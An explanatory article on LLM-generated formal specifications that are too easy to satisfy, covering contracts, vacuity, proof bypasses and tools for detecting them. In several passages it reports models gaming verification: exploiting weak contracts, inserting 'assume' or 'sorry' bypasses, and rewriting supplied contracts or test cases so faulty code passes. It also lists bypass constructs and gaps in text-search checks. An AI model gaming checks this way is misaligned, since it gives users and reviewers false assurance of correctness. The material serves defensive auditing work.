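# Specifications that are too easy to satisfy in LLM-generated code

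## What a specification is and when it is too easy to satisfy

A specification is a checkable statement of what a program must do. It may be a formal contract written alongside the code, the statement of a theorem about the code, or a set of tests. Formal verification means proving, with a machine-checked proof, that a program meets its specification on every possible input. The idea dates from the 1960s, but the proofs took so much expert labour that people mostly reserved formal verification for software such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptography. That is changing now that large language models (LLMs) can write programs, specifications and proofs, sometimes all three for the same task.

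A verified program can still be wrong, because the proof shows only that the program satisfies the specification. The specification may not match the requirement, which is what the person asking for the program wants. Tan (2026) points out in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that if the specification is subtly wrong or incomplete, the bug survives the proof. An easy specification is one that some program can satisfy while violating the requirement.

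Human experts also write specifications that are too easy to satisfy. IronFleet is a distributed system written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet and found that its specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once, although the implementation ensured it. When they disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, the system still verified, so the proof was no evidence that the original code handled duplicates correctly.

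### Contracts and what a verifier establishes

Three tools are common in work on LLM-written verified code. Dafny is a programming language whose verifier passes most of the proof work to an automatic solver. Verus does much the same for Rust programs. Lean is an interactive proof assistant, so a person or a model writes the proof and Lean checks each step. The specification in Lean is the statement of a theorem.

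In Dafny and Verus, the specification is a contract with two parts. The precondition (keyword "requires") is what the method may assume about its input, and the caller has to establish it. The postcondition (keyword "ensures") is what must then hold of the output. The implementer has to establish it, and the caller may rely on it.

Take a method that should return the largest number in a non-empty list. A good contract for it in Dafny looks like this:

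```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
  ensures m in a
```

The "requires" line restricts the method to non-empty lists. Under the first "ensures" line, the result must be at least as large as every element, and under the second, it must be a member of the list. For the list [5, 3, 7], only 7 meets both conditions.

If a body for this method verifies, and the code contains no construct that makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, then the postconditions hold for every non-empty list of integers. Dafny also proves that the method terminates and has no runtime errors such as out-of-bounds indexing or division by zero, so verification gives some assurance even with an empty contract. But it doesn't establish that the method does the right thing. The official Dafny tutorial says the proof shows that the code matches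 the annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!"

Getting a formal specification correct can be slow. Tan gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalise a result in advanced mathematics in Lean. A team of expert mathematicians needed a month to translate the statement of the key intermediate theorem, before proving any of it. Contracts for everyday code are far simpler, but the person reading one still has to judge whether the formal text means what the informal request meant.

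### Strong, weak, vacuous and infeasible

Silva and colleagues give definitions that make "too easy" at least partly precise. A specification is a pair (P, Q). The precondition P is a condition on an input x, and the postcondition Q is a condition on x and an output y. The output includes both the returned values and anything in memory that the method may change. The permitted inputs are those that satisfy P, and a program M meets the specification if Q(x, M(x)) holds for every permitted x.

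Now collect, for a given input, all the outputs that the postcondition would accept:

A(x) = { y : Q(x, y) }

This is the set of allowed outputs, and the four definitions follow from its size.

- A specification is **strong** if there is at least one permitted input and A(x) has exactly one member for every permitted input.
- It is **weak** if A(x) has more than one member for some permitted input.
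- It is **vacuous** if no input satisfies the precondition.
- It is **infeasible** if A(x) is empty for some permitted input.

The definitions assume deterministic programs. A randomised program could return different outputs for the same input, so different outputs would not show that they came from different programs.

The contract for the maximum is strong. Suppose it allowed both m and n for the same list. Both are in the list and at least as large as everything in it, so m ≥ n and n ≥ m, and therefore m = n. With small changes, the contract no longer guarantees a unique result, as the following table shows for the list [5, 3, 7].

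| What the contract says of the result | Allowed outputs for [5, 3, 7] | Kind | A wrong program that verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least every element, and in the list | 7 | strong | none |
| At least every element | 7, 8, 9 and so on | weak | add up the absolute values (15) |
| In the list | 3, 5, 7 | weak | return the first element (5) |
| "ensures true" | every integer | weak, and trivial | return 0 |
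| Anything at all, for a list that is both empty and non-empty | no permitted input | vacuous | any program |
| Equal to the first element | 5 | strong | return the first element (5) |
| Greater than every element, and in the list | none | infeasible | none, since no program verifies |

The program that returns 15 has to add up absolute values. A plain sum would not verify, because the verifier considers every list, and for [5, −3] the sum is 2, which is less than 5. An easy specification therefore still rules out some programs, but a program that satisfies it without doing what was intended can look like real work, with a loop, an invariant and a valid proof.

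Vacuous contracts are different because any program satisfies them. The proof has to cover every permitted input, and there are none, so even a body that divides by zero verifies. Infeasible contracts fail in the opposite way and do little harm here, because nobody will ever be shown a program that verifies against one. The "requires" line in the good contract is legitimate because it keeps the contract from being infeasible. Without it, the empty list would be a permitted input, and no number is a member of the empty list.

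Papers use these words differently. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) applies "vacuous" to specifications whose central condition fails to capture the requirement, whether or not any input meets the precondition. One of its examples is the postcondition "result >= 0", which the one-line body "result := 0" satisfies while the shipped code is wrong. Under the definitions above, that contract is weak. Such contracts appear in model-written material. Silva and colleagues show one from VeriEquivBench, a benchmark that an LLM helped build from programming exercises. The task is to find the smallest number of rungs to add to a ladder, but the contract requires only that the answer not be negative.

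The table's "equal to the first element" contract is strong, since it allows exactly one output for every list, but it is wrong. It agrees with the requirement only on lists whose largest element comes first. One can prove or refute a specification's strength by analyzing the specification alone, but checking whether it fits the requirement also takes knowledge of the requirement.

*Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) uses related terms that have the same limitation. It calls a specification "consistent" if everything the specification states is true of a given program, and "complete" if it states every functional property that holds of that program. Both terms compare the specification only with the program, so if a buggy program returns the first element, "equal to the first element" is consistent and complete. This is reasonable for the paper's purpose,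 which was to test how well models understand code that people had already checked by hand. When the code is unchecked, a specification can be complete in this sense without covering the requirement.

### When several answers are right

Weakness is not always a fault in a specification, but it is in the first contract that the Dafny tutorial gives for its Find method. Find should return an index where a key occurs in an array, or a negative number if the key is absent. The contract requires only that if the index is not negative, the key is at that index. The tutorial hints that a single statement is enough to satisfy this, and "index := -1" does so for every array and key. The contract is easy as well as weak because it allows a search that never finds anything, which the requirement plainly rules out.

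The tutorial then adds a clause requiring that the key be nowhere in the array if the index is negative, which closes the gap. The contract is still weak by the definition, because in the array [7, 3, 7] the key 7 occurs at indices 0 and 2, and the contract allows either. Both answers are correct, since the task was to find *a* place where the key occurs.

If the user had wanted the first occurrence, the same contract would be too easy to satisfy. Silva and colleagues make the same distinction. A weak specification cannot fully capture a task that has a single correct answer, but for other tasks, weakness alone does not show that the specification is inadequate. Requiring Find to return the first occurrence when any would do would exclude an ordinary binary search on a sorted array, which may return the position of any of several equal elements. This is difficult in practice because users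 often do not say whether they care which answer they get, and may not have thought about it.

### Which changes make a contract easier

A contract becomes easier to satisfy when its postcondition gets weaker or its precondition gets stronger. A weaker postcondition allows more outputs, while a stronger precondition allows fewer inputs and so leaves the proof fewer cases to cover. Either way, every program that met the old contract also meets the new one, and usually some other programs do too.

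A stronger precondition makes a specification easier to satisfy. This is easy to get backwards, since "stronger" sounds safer. In an exercise in the Dafny tutorial, the method Abs should return the absolute value of an integer x, and it has a full and correct set of postconditions. The exercise replaces the body with "y := x + 2", which does not compute the absolute value, and asks for a precondition under which the method verifies. The precondition x == −1 works, because x + 2 and the absolute value of x are then both 1. With the body "y := x + 1", the only solution would be x = −1/2, which is not an integer, so the method verifies only under a precondition that no input meets, and the contract becomes vacuous.

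The same trick works on the list maximum. If the specification keeps both postconditions but also requires the list to have length one, a program that returns the first element verifies. Its proof does not cover longer lists such as [5, 3, 7]. A reviewer who read only the "ensures" lines would find nothing wrong.

Adding a precondition to make a failing proof succeed is nevertheless a normal part of verification. The tutorial does this for a method that returns x + y as "more" and x − y as "less", with the postcondition less < x < more. Dafny rejects the method because y might be zero or negative, and the tutorial fixes this by requiring 0 < y. This is the same kind of edit as the one to Abs. The two differ in whether the user needs the excluded inputs, and the verifier has no information about that.

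Verified callers can expose some specifications that are too easy to satisfy. Dafny requires a proof of the precondition at every call, so a verified caller cannot use a method that accepts only x == −1 with any other number. Weak postconditions also cause problems for callers, because Dafny checks a call using the method's contract and ignores its body. If the contract of Abs guarantees only that the result is not negative, a caller cannot prove that Abs(3) is 3, even when the body computes the absolute value correctly. In a large verified system, these failed proofs should expose many easy contracts. This check is missing when a method is written as a standalone exercise, which has no callers, or is called from unverified code, which can pass it any input.

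### Tests as specifications

A test suite is also a specification, one that covers finitely many inputs. The introduction to Verus on its developers' blog starts with a function that should return the larger of two numbers but mistakenly returns the smaller. A test with 4 and 4 passes, while a test with 4 and 3 fails and reveals the bug. A test with an exact expected answer allows only one output for the input it tries and any output for all other inputs.

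Suppose the only test for the list maximum expects 7 for [5, 3, 7]. A program that returns the last element passes, and so does one that always returns 7. If we add a test that expects 7 for [7, 3, 5], the last-element program fails, but the constant 7 still passes. It fails once we add a test that expects 2 for [2, 1]. A program that looks up the expected answers in a table will pass no matter how many tests we add, which matters if the program's author can see the tests.

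A test can be stronger evidence than a proof. The program that adds up absolute values verifies against "at least every element" for all lists, but a single test on [5, 3, 7] catches the error because the program returns 15 instead of 7. The proof covers every input but establishes only a lower bound on each output, while the test checks the exact output for one input. Tests can also check a property instead of an exact answer. For example, the Verus introduction asserts that the result is one of the two inputs and at least as large as both, which is the list-maximum contract for two elements. A verifier can check such a property for all inputs, but the property may be too weak to rule out wrong programs.

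### Specification gaming

Machine learning researchers met the same problem in the objectives they set for learning systems and called it specification gaming. The term goes back at least to 2018, when Victoria Krakovna published a collection of cases as *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She conceded that the category was somewhat vague, and meant it for behaviour that is clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

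In their main example, the designers wanted a simulated robot to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot turned the red block upside down. A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. These missing conditions play the same role as "is in the list" in the maximum example. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm, and add that a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. If that carries over to code, a contract that caused no trouble with one model may cause trouble with its successor.

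In the Lego case, the designers wrote the objective and the robot exploited it. The equivalent in code is a user supplying the contract "at least every element" and a model responding with the sum of absolute values. Tan saw this kind of behaviour in models he trained with a verifier's verdict as the reward, and calls it specification hacking.

Writing an easy specification is different from exploiting one. Suppose a user asks for the largest element, and the model writes a contract that requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. The program may still compute the maximum correctly, in which case the user has correct code and a proof that is worth little. The harm comes later, as it could have with IronFleet, when someone introduces a bug into the body and the verifier still accepts it. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a related problem, reward tampering, in which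 an agent alters its objective instead of exploiting it as written. They observe that people who set tasks commonly assume that the agent's actions cannot affect the specification. That assumption is false when a model writes its own contract or has permission to edit one.

In code, specification gaming can mean writing an easy specification, weakening an adequate one, or exploiting one that somebody else wrote. Each can also happen by mistake. When the user wrote the contract and the model wrote only the program, a reviewer can start by comparing the program with the requirement. A contract written by the model needs to be compared with the requirement before its proof is useful.

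## Checking that something was proved

Before comparing a contract with the requirement, a reviewer should rule out the cases in which the verifier proved little or nothing. This is quick, and most of it needs no knowledge of what the program is for. The contract may have no postcondition. The code may contain a proof bypass, a construct that makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. The model may have changed a contract it was given. The preconditions may contradict each other, in which case the proof covers no inputs.

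### Is there a postcondition?

Here is the list-maximum method again, with a wrong body and no postcondition:

```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
{
  m := a[0];
}

method Main() {
  var t := Max([5, 3, 7]);
  expect t == 7;
}
```

Dafny accepts this file. Without an "ensures" line, it has nothing to prove about m except that a[0] exists, which follows from the precondition. The "expect" statement is a run-time test, although it looks like a specification. The verifier assumes its condition, and the compiled program checks it. The test fails when the file is run, because Max returns 5, but someone who reads only the verifier's verdict will see a success.

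Models can produce a great deal of code like this. *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, 2025) provides evidence from a pipeline, built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, that writes Python by way of Dafny. The user describes a task in English, and the model turns it into a Dafny specification, which it explains in English. Once the user agrees, the model writes a body and a proof, and tries again until Dafny accepts them. Dafny's compiler then translates the result into Python. The user never sees any Dafny, so has no chance to notice a missing postcondition.

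In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced this pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7. They ran it on three sets of Python exercises, with ten attempts per problem, and looked at what the accepted files contained.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 1,625 (99.1%) | 2,217 (97.2%) | 9,731 (92.2%) |
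| Share of accepted files with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Share of accepted files with a postcondition that names a predicate or function from the specification file | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The 10.6% figure excludes 26 files that had a postcondition but failed to compile or to run in the test harness. Including them raises the figure to 10.9%.

So roughly nine in ten of the "verified" files, or more, had no postcondition. For those files, Dafny had proved little more than that the program terminates and has no run-time errors. On LiveCodeBench, 9,448 of the programs Dafny accepted reached the benchmark's tests and at most 5,819 passed, so at least 3,629 accepted programs failed. On HumanEval, whose problems are easier, 92.6% of attempts passed the basic tests, but the proofs can explain little of that success.

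Vempaty and colleagues think the prompt is a plausible cause. The pipeline shows the model a worked example of a method that should find the first 13 in a list, with a description, a placeholder body and three "expect" tests, but no postcondition. The system prompt that Li and colleagues print asks for a method signature, the description and the tests, and does not mention postconditions either. A model that copies this pattern will produce what the table shows. But nobody has tested this explanation by adding a postcondition to the example and counting again, and all the figures come from one model. The pipeline also allows postconditions, since another example in the same paper requires a method to return exactly the value of a recursive function that defines the sequence the user asked for. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the practice of reporting a single verification rate, and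 not the pipeline.

Having a postcondition does not indicate that the code is correct. In the same runs, programs with a postcondition passed the tests less often than programs without one, by 14.0, 6.5 and 9.4 percentage points on the three benchmarks. Writing a postcondition probably does not make code worse. The model wrote more postconditions on the harder benchmarks, and may also have written more on the harder problems within each benchmark.

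A search for the word "ensures" finds the files with no postcondition, but it cannot tell a real one from "ensures true". Vempaty and colleagues propose a slightly stricter check, the ensures-binding gate. It is meant for pipelines that keep the specification in a separate file, where a named predicate, say MaxCorrect(a, m), states what a correct answer is. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the method's "ensures" clauses, Preds(S) the predicates and functions that the specification file declares, and Ids(Eᵢ) the names that occur in clause Eᵢ. The gate accepts the method if and only if

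n ≥ 1, and some clause Eᵢ and some p in Preds(S) satisfy p ∈ Ids(Eᵢ).

At least one postcondition has to mention something that the specification file defines, but a method can also have minor postconditions that don't. The check uses only the program's syntax and takes less than 10 milliseconds per component.

The gate can reject meaningful postconditions and accept trivial ones. It would reject the good contract for the list maximum because the two "ensures" lines state the conditions directly instead of naming a predicate. It would accept "ensures MaxCorrect(a, m)" even if the specification file defined MaxCorrect(a, m) as "true", which places no requirement on the result. Because the gate checks only for the name, it would also accept "ensures MaxCorrect(a, m) || true", even with a proper definition of MaxCorrect.

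For this reason, the 1.9% on HumanEval in the paper's abstract is less informative than the 5.3%. The 1.9% figure measures whether the files follow a convention that Li and colleagues never adopted. Another 3.4% of the accepted files had postconditions that named nothing from the specification file, and some of those may have been good.

The convention comes from VCG, a pipeline that Vempaty and colleagues built, so they are comparing another group's design with their own standard. They report that about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted in an early version of VCG failed the gate, and concede that nobody can validate this estimate without the original records. All 18,008 verified components that VCG now ships pass the gate, but only because VCG downgrades any that fail. Passing does not guarantee that a component is correct, since between 11% and 15% of VCG's fully verified Rust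 programs failed hidden tests.

Someone judging a single result is better off reading the "ensures" lines and following every name in them to its definition. This is slower than the gate, which takes 10 milliseconds, but it avoids both of the gate's errors.

### Are there proof bypasses?

Code can have a complete contract but no proof that it satisfies the contract. Every verifier has some way to skip a proof, because people build verified programs piece by piece and need to check the finished pieces before the rest is done. The worked example in the pipeline of Li and colleagues skips a proof legitimately. Its placeholder body is the statement "assume {:axiom} false", with a comment marking where the model should put its code. An "assume" statement makes Dafny take a condition as given from that point on, and anything follows from a false condition. If the placeholder stays in the file,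 the method verifies against any contract, including the good one for the list maximum.

The assumed condition need not be false. The body can set m to 0 and then assume that 0 is in the list and at least as large as every element. This also verifies, and it looks less suspicious. The following table lists the common bypasses in the three tools.

| Tool | Construct | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | "assume" | takes a condition as given |
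| Dafny | {:axiom}, or a lemma or method with no body | takes a contract on trust |
| Dafny | {:verify false} | switches off the proof for one declaration |
| Dafny | {:extern} | trusts code outside Dafny to meet the contract |
| Verus | "assume" and "admit" | take a condition, or everything, as given |
| Verus | the attribute "external_body" | trusts the contract without checking the body |
| Verus | the attribute "external" | makes Verus ignore the function |
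| Lean | "sorry" | stands in for any missing proof |
| Lean | "axiom" | declares a statement true |

For Dafny and Verus, the usual check is a text search. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes Dafny programs and repairs them using the verifier's error messages. The system rejects any file that contains "assume", {:axiom}, {:verify false} or {:extern}. Silva and colleagues ban a similar list from the parts of a file that their tool fills in. They also ban declarations without a body, which a text search can miss because there is no keyword to find. A search also misses bypasses in included files unless it is run on those files too, and these bypasses are just as effective.

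Benchmarks can reasonably ban all of these constructs, but some are legitimate in real projects. For example, Dafny programs normally use `{:extern}` to call libraries written in other languages. In a real project, a reviewer therefore has to ask, for each search result, what the proof would still establish if the trusted claim were false.

Lean has a better method, because it records what each proof depends on. The command "#print axioms", followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the proof uses, either directly or through lemmas, including imported ones. If the proof or any lemma it depends on uses "sorry", the list includes "sorryAx". Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms, so any other entry needs an explanation.

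Tan relies on this kind of check in Dalek-Bench, a benchmark he built from a Lean project that verifies parts of a cryptography library. Each task gives the model a main theorem, usually with helper theorems, and has "sorry" in place of every proof. The model has to prove all of them, and the grader rejects a solution that depends on a forbidden axiom or on the original proofs that Tan removed. Checking only the main theorem's proof would not be enough, because it can look finished while using a helper whose own proof is still "sorry". The median task has 10 helpers, and the largest has 179.

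An axiom audit does not check the theorem's statement, so a proof of a trivial theorem can have the same clean list of axioms as a proof of a hard one. The ensures-binding gate checks the contract but does not detect a proof that relies on {:axiom}. A pipeline needs both kinds of check, especially because models can learn to use bypasses when their training rewards verification.

### Did the model change the contract?

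When a user or a benchmark supplies the contract, a model that cannot meet it may change the contract instead. Li and colleagues saw this with test cases when they asked a model to write a Python function without using Dafny. The function returned wrong values, so they told the model that its code failed the test cases in their request. Sometimes the model corrected the code, but occasionally it rewrote their test cases to match the faulty code.

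When a task supplies a contract, Tan counts a program as a strict success only if it verifies, avoids forbidden constructs and leaves the contract unchanged. The protected parts are the method's signature and types, its "requires" and "ensures" clauses, and any annotations the task provides about termination or about which memory the method may change. Tan's two examples of edits that fail are replacing "ensures sorted(a)" with "ensures true" and adding "requires a.Length == 0", so that the method has to work only for empty arrays.

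Breen and colleagues use a looser comparison. Their program extracts all the "requires" and "ensures" clauses from the original file and the model's file, and checks that every original clause also appears in the model's file. The model can therefore add helper methods and lemmas with their own contracts, but its file is rejected if an original clause has been deleted or reworded.

This rule alone does not catch added preconditions. If the model adds "requires |a| == 1" to the contract for the list maximum, all the original clauses are still there, so the subset test passes even though the contract is now easier to satisfy. The preconditions of the method the user asked for should therefore stay unchanged.

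A model can also change what the clauses mean without editing them. If the contract says "ensures MaxCorrect(a, m)", redefining MaxCorrect as "true" makes that clause hold for any result. Breen and colleagues use a second language model to check the file for cheating that the fixed rules do not cover, and they give a predicate rewritten to be trivially true as an example.

Silva and colleagues use a stricter comparison that catches both added preconditions and changed definitions. A person or model completing one of their files may write only between certain markers. Their validator generates a fresh template from the original source, empties the marked regions of the submitted file, and requires the two to be identical byte for byte. Even a change of spacing outside the regions fails the check, and the method works only if a tool assembles the file. When a model has edited a project freely,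 a reviewer can get much the same assurance by copying the original contract, and every definition it uses, back into the new version and running the verifier again.

In *AxDafny*, a candidate program goes through the subset test and the search for bypasses, then Dafny, and finally the reviewing model. When a check fails, the writing model gets the reason, such as the offending lines or Dafny's error message, and can make up to 20 attempts in total. With this loop, the system verified 56.4% of 250 competition problems, compared with 11.6% for GPT-5.5 with a single attempt. Breen and colleagues do not report how many candidates each check rejected, so it is hard to tell how often the models tried to cheat or how much the reviewing model adds. Telling a model which line broke a rule can also help it find a wording that the rule misses, which is one reason to end with a check that does not depend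 on a fixed list.

All of this protects the supplied contract, and is useful only if that contract is adequate. Breen and colleagues drafted their contracts with a model's help and audited them before release. An automatic check found a postcondition in every contract and none that was trivially true. A language model compared each contract with the original problem statement and flagged 14 of the 250 (5.6%) as not matching. One of these required a collection of chosen objects but did not forbid choosing the same object twice. The team corrected all 14. They also tried placeholder bodies, as well as programs that return a constant or an empty result, which they could generate in 234 cases. None of these verified. The 5.6% does not estimate how often a model's first draft is wrong, because it excludes the tasks that the team removed during review.

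They then compiled verified solutions to Python and ran them on the original competition tests. Of the 127 solutions to easy and medium problems, 38 passed and 89 ran out of time or memory. None failed for giving a wrong answer. This is evidence for the quality of the contracts, but less than it might seem, since a program that runs out of time never produces an answer to check. Some of the slowness comes from Dafny's translation into Python, but the contracts were also still too easy to satisfy. Competition problems set a time limit, which the contracts generally left out, and a contract without one accepts a program that would take years.

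### Can any input meet the preconditions?

A contract with a good postcondition, no bypasses and no edits can still be vacuous if its preconditions contradict each other. Hardware engineers have dealt with a closely related problem for decades when using model checkers, tools that examine every state a design can reach to decide whether a property always holds. *How Vacuous is Vacuous?* gives the standard example. The property "a request is followed by an acknowledgment" holds in a design that never makes a request. The tool reports success, although the design may be unable to acknowledge anything.

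Beer and colleagues identified this kind of false success and found an efficient way to detect it, according to the short history in *Bounded Loops* (2026). Kupferman and Vardi (2003), in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, then proposed a stronger definition, under which every part of a property must affect whether the property holds. To test a part, one can replace it with something harder to satisfy and run the tool again. In the example, we replace the acknowledgment with "false". The new property requires every request to be followed by something impossible, so it can only hold if there are no requests. If the tool still proves it, the first proof was vacuous.

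The same idea works in Dafny. The reviewer puts the statement "assert false" at the start of the method's body. Dafny has to prove an "assert", unlike an "assume", and at that point it has little to use except the preconditions. If the proof succeeds, the preconditions contradict each other. For example, it succeeds immediately for a contract that requires a list to be both empty and non-empty. At the end of the body, the statement also detects an earlier "assume false", but it gives a false alarm if the method always returns before reaching it. Silva and colleagues add the statement to the end of the method they use to prove that a specification is strong, and they reject the specification if Dafny can prove the assertion.

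If Dafny fails to prove "assert false", that is weaker evidence, because its solver is incomplete, meaning that it cannot prove every true statement. Suppose a method requires three positive integers with x³ + y³ = z³. No such integers exist, but this is a case of Fermat's Last Theorem, and an automatic solver is very unlikely to find the proof. The "assert false" would then fail, as it does for a sound contract. Silva and colleagues acknowledge this limit and assume that the specifications they certify as strong have preconditions that some input can meet.

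An example input is better evidence, because a single input that meets the preconditions proves that they can be satisfied. It is also easy to check by running code. Silva and colleagues note that Dafny may time out trying to prove that a particular list of 100 elements is sorted, whereas a compiled program can compare the elements directly. It is best to choose an input that the user would care about. A contract with the precondition "the list has length one" is not vacuous, since many lists meet it, but trying [5, 3, 7] immediately shows that it excludes ordinary inputs.

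Replacing a part with "false" can also expose "if this, then that" postconditions whose condition is never true. The first contract for Find in the Dafny tutorial has such a postcondition, and a program that always returns −1 satisfies it. That program still verifies when the postcondition is changed to "if the index is not negative, then false", which shows that it never returns a real index. A working search fails the changed postcondition, as it should. The preconditions of Find can be met, so the contract is weak rather than vacuous, but the proof is vacuous for this program.

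Not every such finding is a fault. A condition may never come true because it describes an error that the rest of the program rightly prevents. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not consider every vacuous property they found a problem. The paper adds that some of the stronger definitions of vacuity require slow algorithms, so users may wait a long time for results that don't interest them.

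The best measurements of vacuity in model-written specifications also come from hardware, where the specification is a set of assertions, mostly of the form "whenever this condition holds, that must follow". JasperGold, a commercial verification tool, can test each assertion for vacuity by looking for a reachable state in which its condition holds. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) applies this test to every assertion its model writes, and *AssertMiner* (2025) uses the rate at which the conditions come true as one measure of quality.

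*LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (Mali and Karfa, 2026) reports counts of the vacuous assertions that two language-model systems, SANGAM and AssertionForge, produced for two hardware designs.

| Design | System | Assertions | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| i2c | SANGAM | 245 | 72 (29.4%) |
| i2c | AssertionForge | 256 | 58 (22.7%) |
| GA_68 | SANGAM | 180 | 39 (21.7%) |
| GA_68 | AssertionForge | 224 | 75 (33.5%) |

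The paper prints 35.88% for the last row, but 75 out of 224 is 33.5%. Over all four rows, 244 of 905 assertions were vacuous, or 27%. These percentages include assertions that failed. The vacuous share must be at least as high among the assertions that the tool proved, which a reviewer would be shown as successes.

Mali and Karfa attribute the problem mainly to names. The model takes a signal's name from the written description, but the actual design has no such signal, so the assertion's condition never comes true. In a smaller trial with a circuit that adds two numbers, 4 of 20 assertions referred to a signal called "tmp" that existed only in the description. One of them required the lowest bit of the sum to be the opposite of its correct value whenever "tmp" is on. This assertion passes if "tmp" never comes on. Coverage figures, which are meant to measure how much of a design the assertions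 exercise, did not reveal the problem. They stayed between 70% and 86% on the tool's overall measure, and Mali and Karfa think the vacuous assertions inflated them.

Two designs are a small sample, one of the two systems is partly Mali and Karfa's own work, and they give no figure for assertions written by people. The rate may also not apply to software contracts. Dafny rejects a contract that mentions an undeclared variable, so the main cause of vacuity in hardware would produce an error message. Other studies of model-written assertions don't establish how common vacuity is. *SpecAlign* (2026) found 46 assertions that JasperGold had proved even though the study's own labels marked them as contradicting the written specification, but it offers vacuity as only one of several explanations. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (Krishnamurthy,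 Chitnis and Prodromakis, 2026) treats vacuity as one of several ways an assertion can be too weak and does not count it separately.

Test suites can pass vacuously too. A test that loops over cases loaded from a file will pass if the file is empty. *Bounded Loops* points out that commercial model checkers now check for vacuity as a standard step, but nothing equivalent exists for the tests and shell commands that usually decide whether an AI agent's work counts as finished. A reviewer can check by hand, as in Dafny, by adding an assertion that must fail inside the loop and running the suite. If the suite still passes, the loop never ran.

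## Checking whether wrong programs also satisfy the specification

A contract can have a postcondition, a genuine proof and preconditions that ordinary inputs meet, and still allow wrong answers. The most direct way to show this is to find a second program that verifies against the same contract but gives a different output. For example, if the contract requires only that the result be at least as large as every element, a program that returns the sum of the elements' absolute values satisfies it.

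Silva and colleagues built a tool, DafnyCert, based on this idea. It takes a Dafny method that already verifies and tries to determine whether its contract is strong, meaning it allows only one output for each permitted input, or weak. The evidence is a file they call a certificate, which anyone can recheck with Dafny and a small validator, without trusting whoever produced it.

### Proving that only one output is possible

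DafnyCert first tries to prove that the contract is strong. It writes an extra method, a harness, that calls the original method twice on equal inputs and claims that the outputs are equal. For the list maximum, a harness would look like this:

```
method MaxCheck(a1: seq<int>, a2: seq<int>)
  returns (m1: int, m2: int)
  requires |a1| > 0 && a1 == a2
  ensures m1 == m2
{
  m1 := Max(a1);
  m2 := Max(a2);
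}
```

This would be pointless if Dafny looked inside Max, because a deterministic program always returns the same output for the same input. But Dafny checks a call using only the contract, so as far as the proof is concerned, the two calls could be running different programs. With P for the precondition and Q for the postcondition, the harness verifies only if Dafny can prove this:

for every x with P(x), and all y₁ and y₂: if Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂), then y₁ = y₂

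The good contract for the maximum allows only one result for each input. If we delete the clause "m in a", the proof of this fails, because the contract then allows both 7 and 8 for [5, 3, 7]. When a method can modify its input, such as an array, DafnyCert gives each call its own copy of the input and compares the final contents as well as the returned values.

A harness can fail to verify even when the contract is strong. *DafnyCert* gives the example of a method that adds up neighbouring elements of a sequence. Its contract fixes the length of the result and the value of every element, so only one result is possible. Dafny still rejected the harness because it did not automatically prove that two sequences with the same length and elements are equal. Adding a few assertions fixed this. Of the 587 contracts that turned out to be strong, 72 needed more extensive additions to the proof, with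 a median of 32 lines, and 59 of those needed a lemma proved by induction. Without the additions, Dafny failed on these 72 after a median of 3.7 seconds, so a longer time limit would probably not have helped.

### Finding a second program

If the harness fails, DafnyCert searches for a program that shows the contract is weak. It compiles the original method to Python, generates up to 200 inputs that meet the precondition, and records what the method returns for each. It then makes mutants, which are copies of the program with a small deliberate change, and uses Dafny to try to verify each one against the unchanged contract. Finally, it runs the verified mutants on the same inputs as the original.

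When the two programs give different outputs for the same input, DafnyCert puts both programs and the input into one file. The contract is weak if Dafny verifies both programs and running the compiled file confirms that the input meets the precondition and the outputs differ.

The ladder exercise from VeriEquivBench shows how little the second program may have to do. Here is its contract, slightly shortened:

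```
method AddMinimumRungs(rungs: array<int>, dist: int)
  returns (result: int)
  requires rungs.Length >= 1 && dist >= 1
  // also requires: heights are positive and strictly increasing
  ensures result >= 0
```

The array gives the heights of a ladder's rungs, and "dist" is the longest step the climber can take. The method should return the smallest number of rungs to add so that the climber can get from the floor to the top. For each gap larger than "dist", the original program adds (gap − 1) / dist, rounded down, to its count.

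DafnyCert's mutant replaces the whole body with "result := 0". Because 0 is not negative, the mutant verifies against the contract, which VeriEquivBench had labelled strong. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1, the original program correctly returns 462, since the climber needs a rung at every height from 1 to 462, but the mutant returns 0.

Crude mutants like this one expose most of the weak contracts. Silva and colleagues ran every type of mutation on a sample of 491 methods from VeriEquivBench, 431 of which have weak contracts, and found a second program that meets the contract for 404. Replacing the body with default values was enough for 73.3% of the 404, although it accounted for only 0.6% of the mutants. Adding a mutation that swaps the first two elements of a list raised the share to 82.2%. So someone with a single contract to judge can begin by hand,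 with a body that returns 0, "false" or an empty list. Breen and colleagues similarly tried constant and empty results against their own contracts. This check takes a minute, but it will not catch a contract with a subtler gap.

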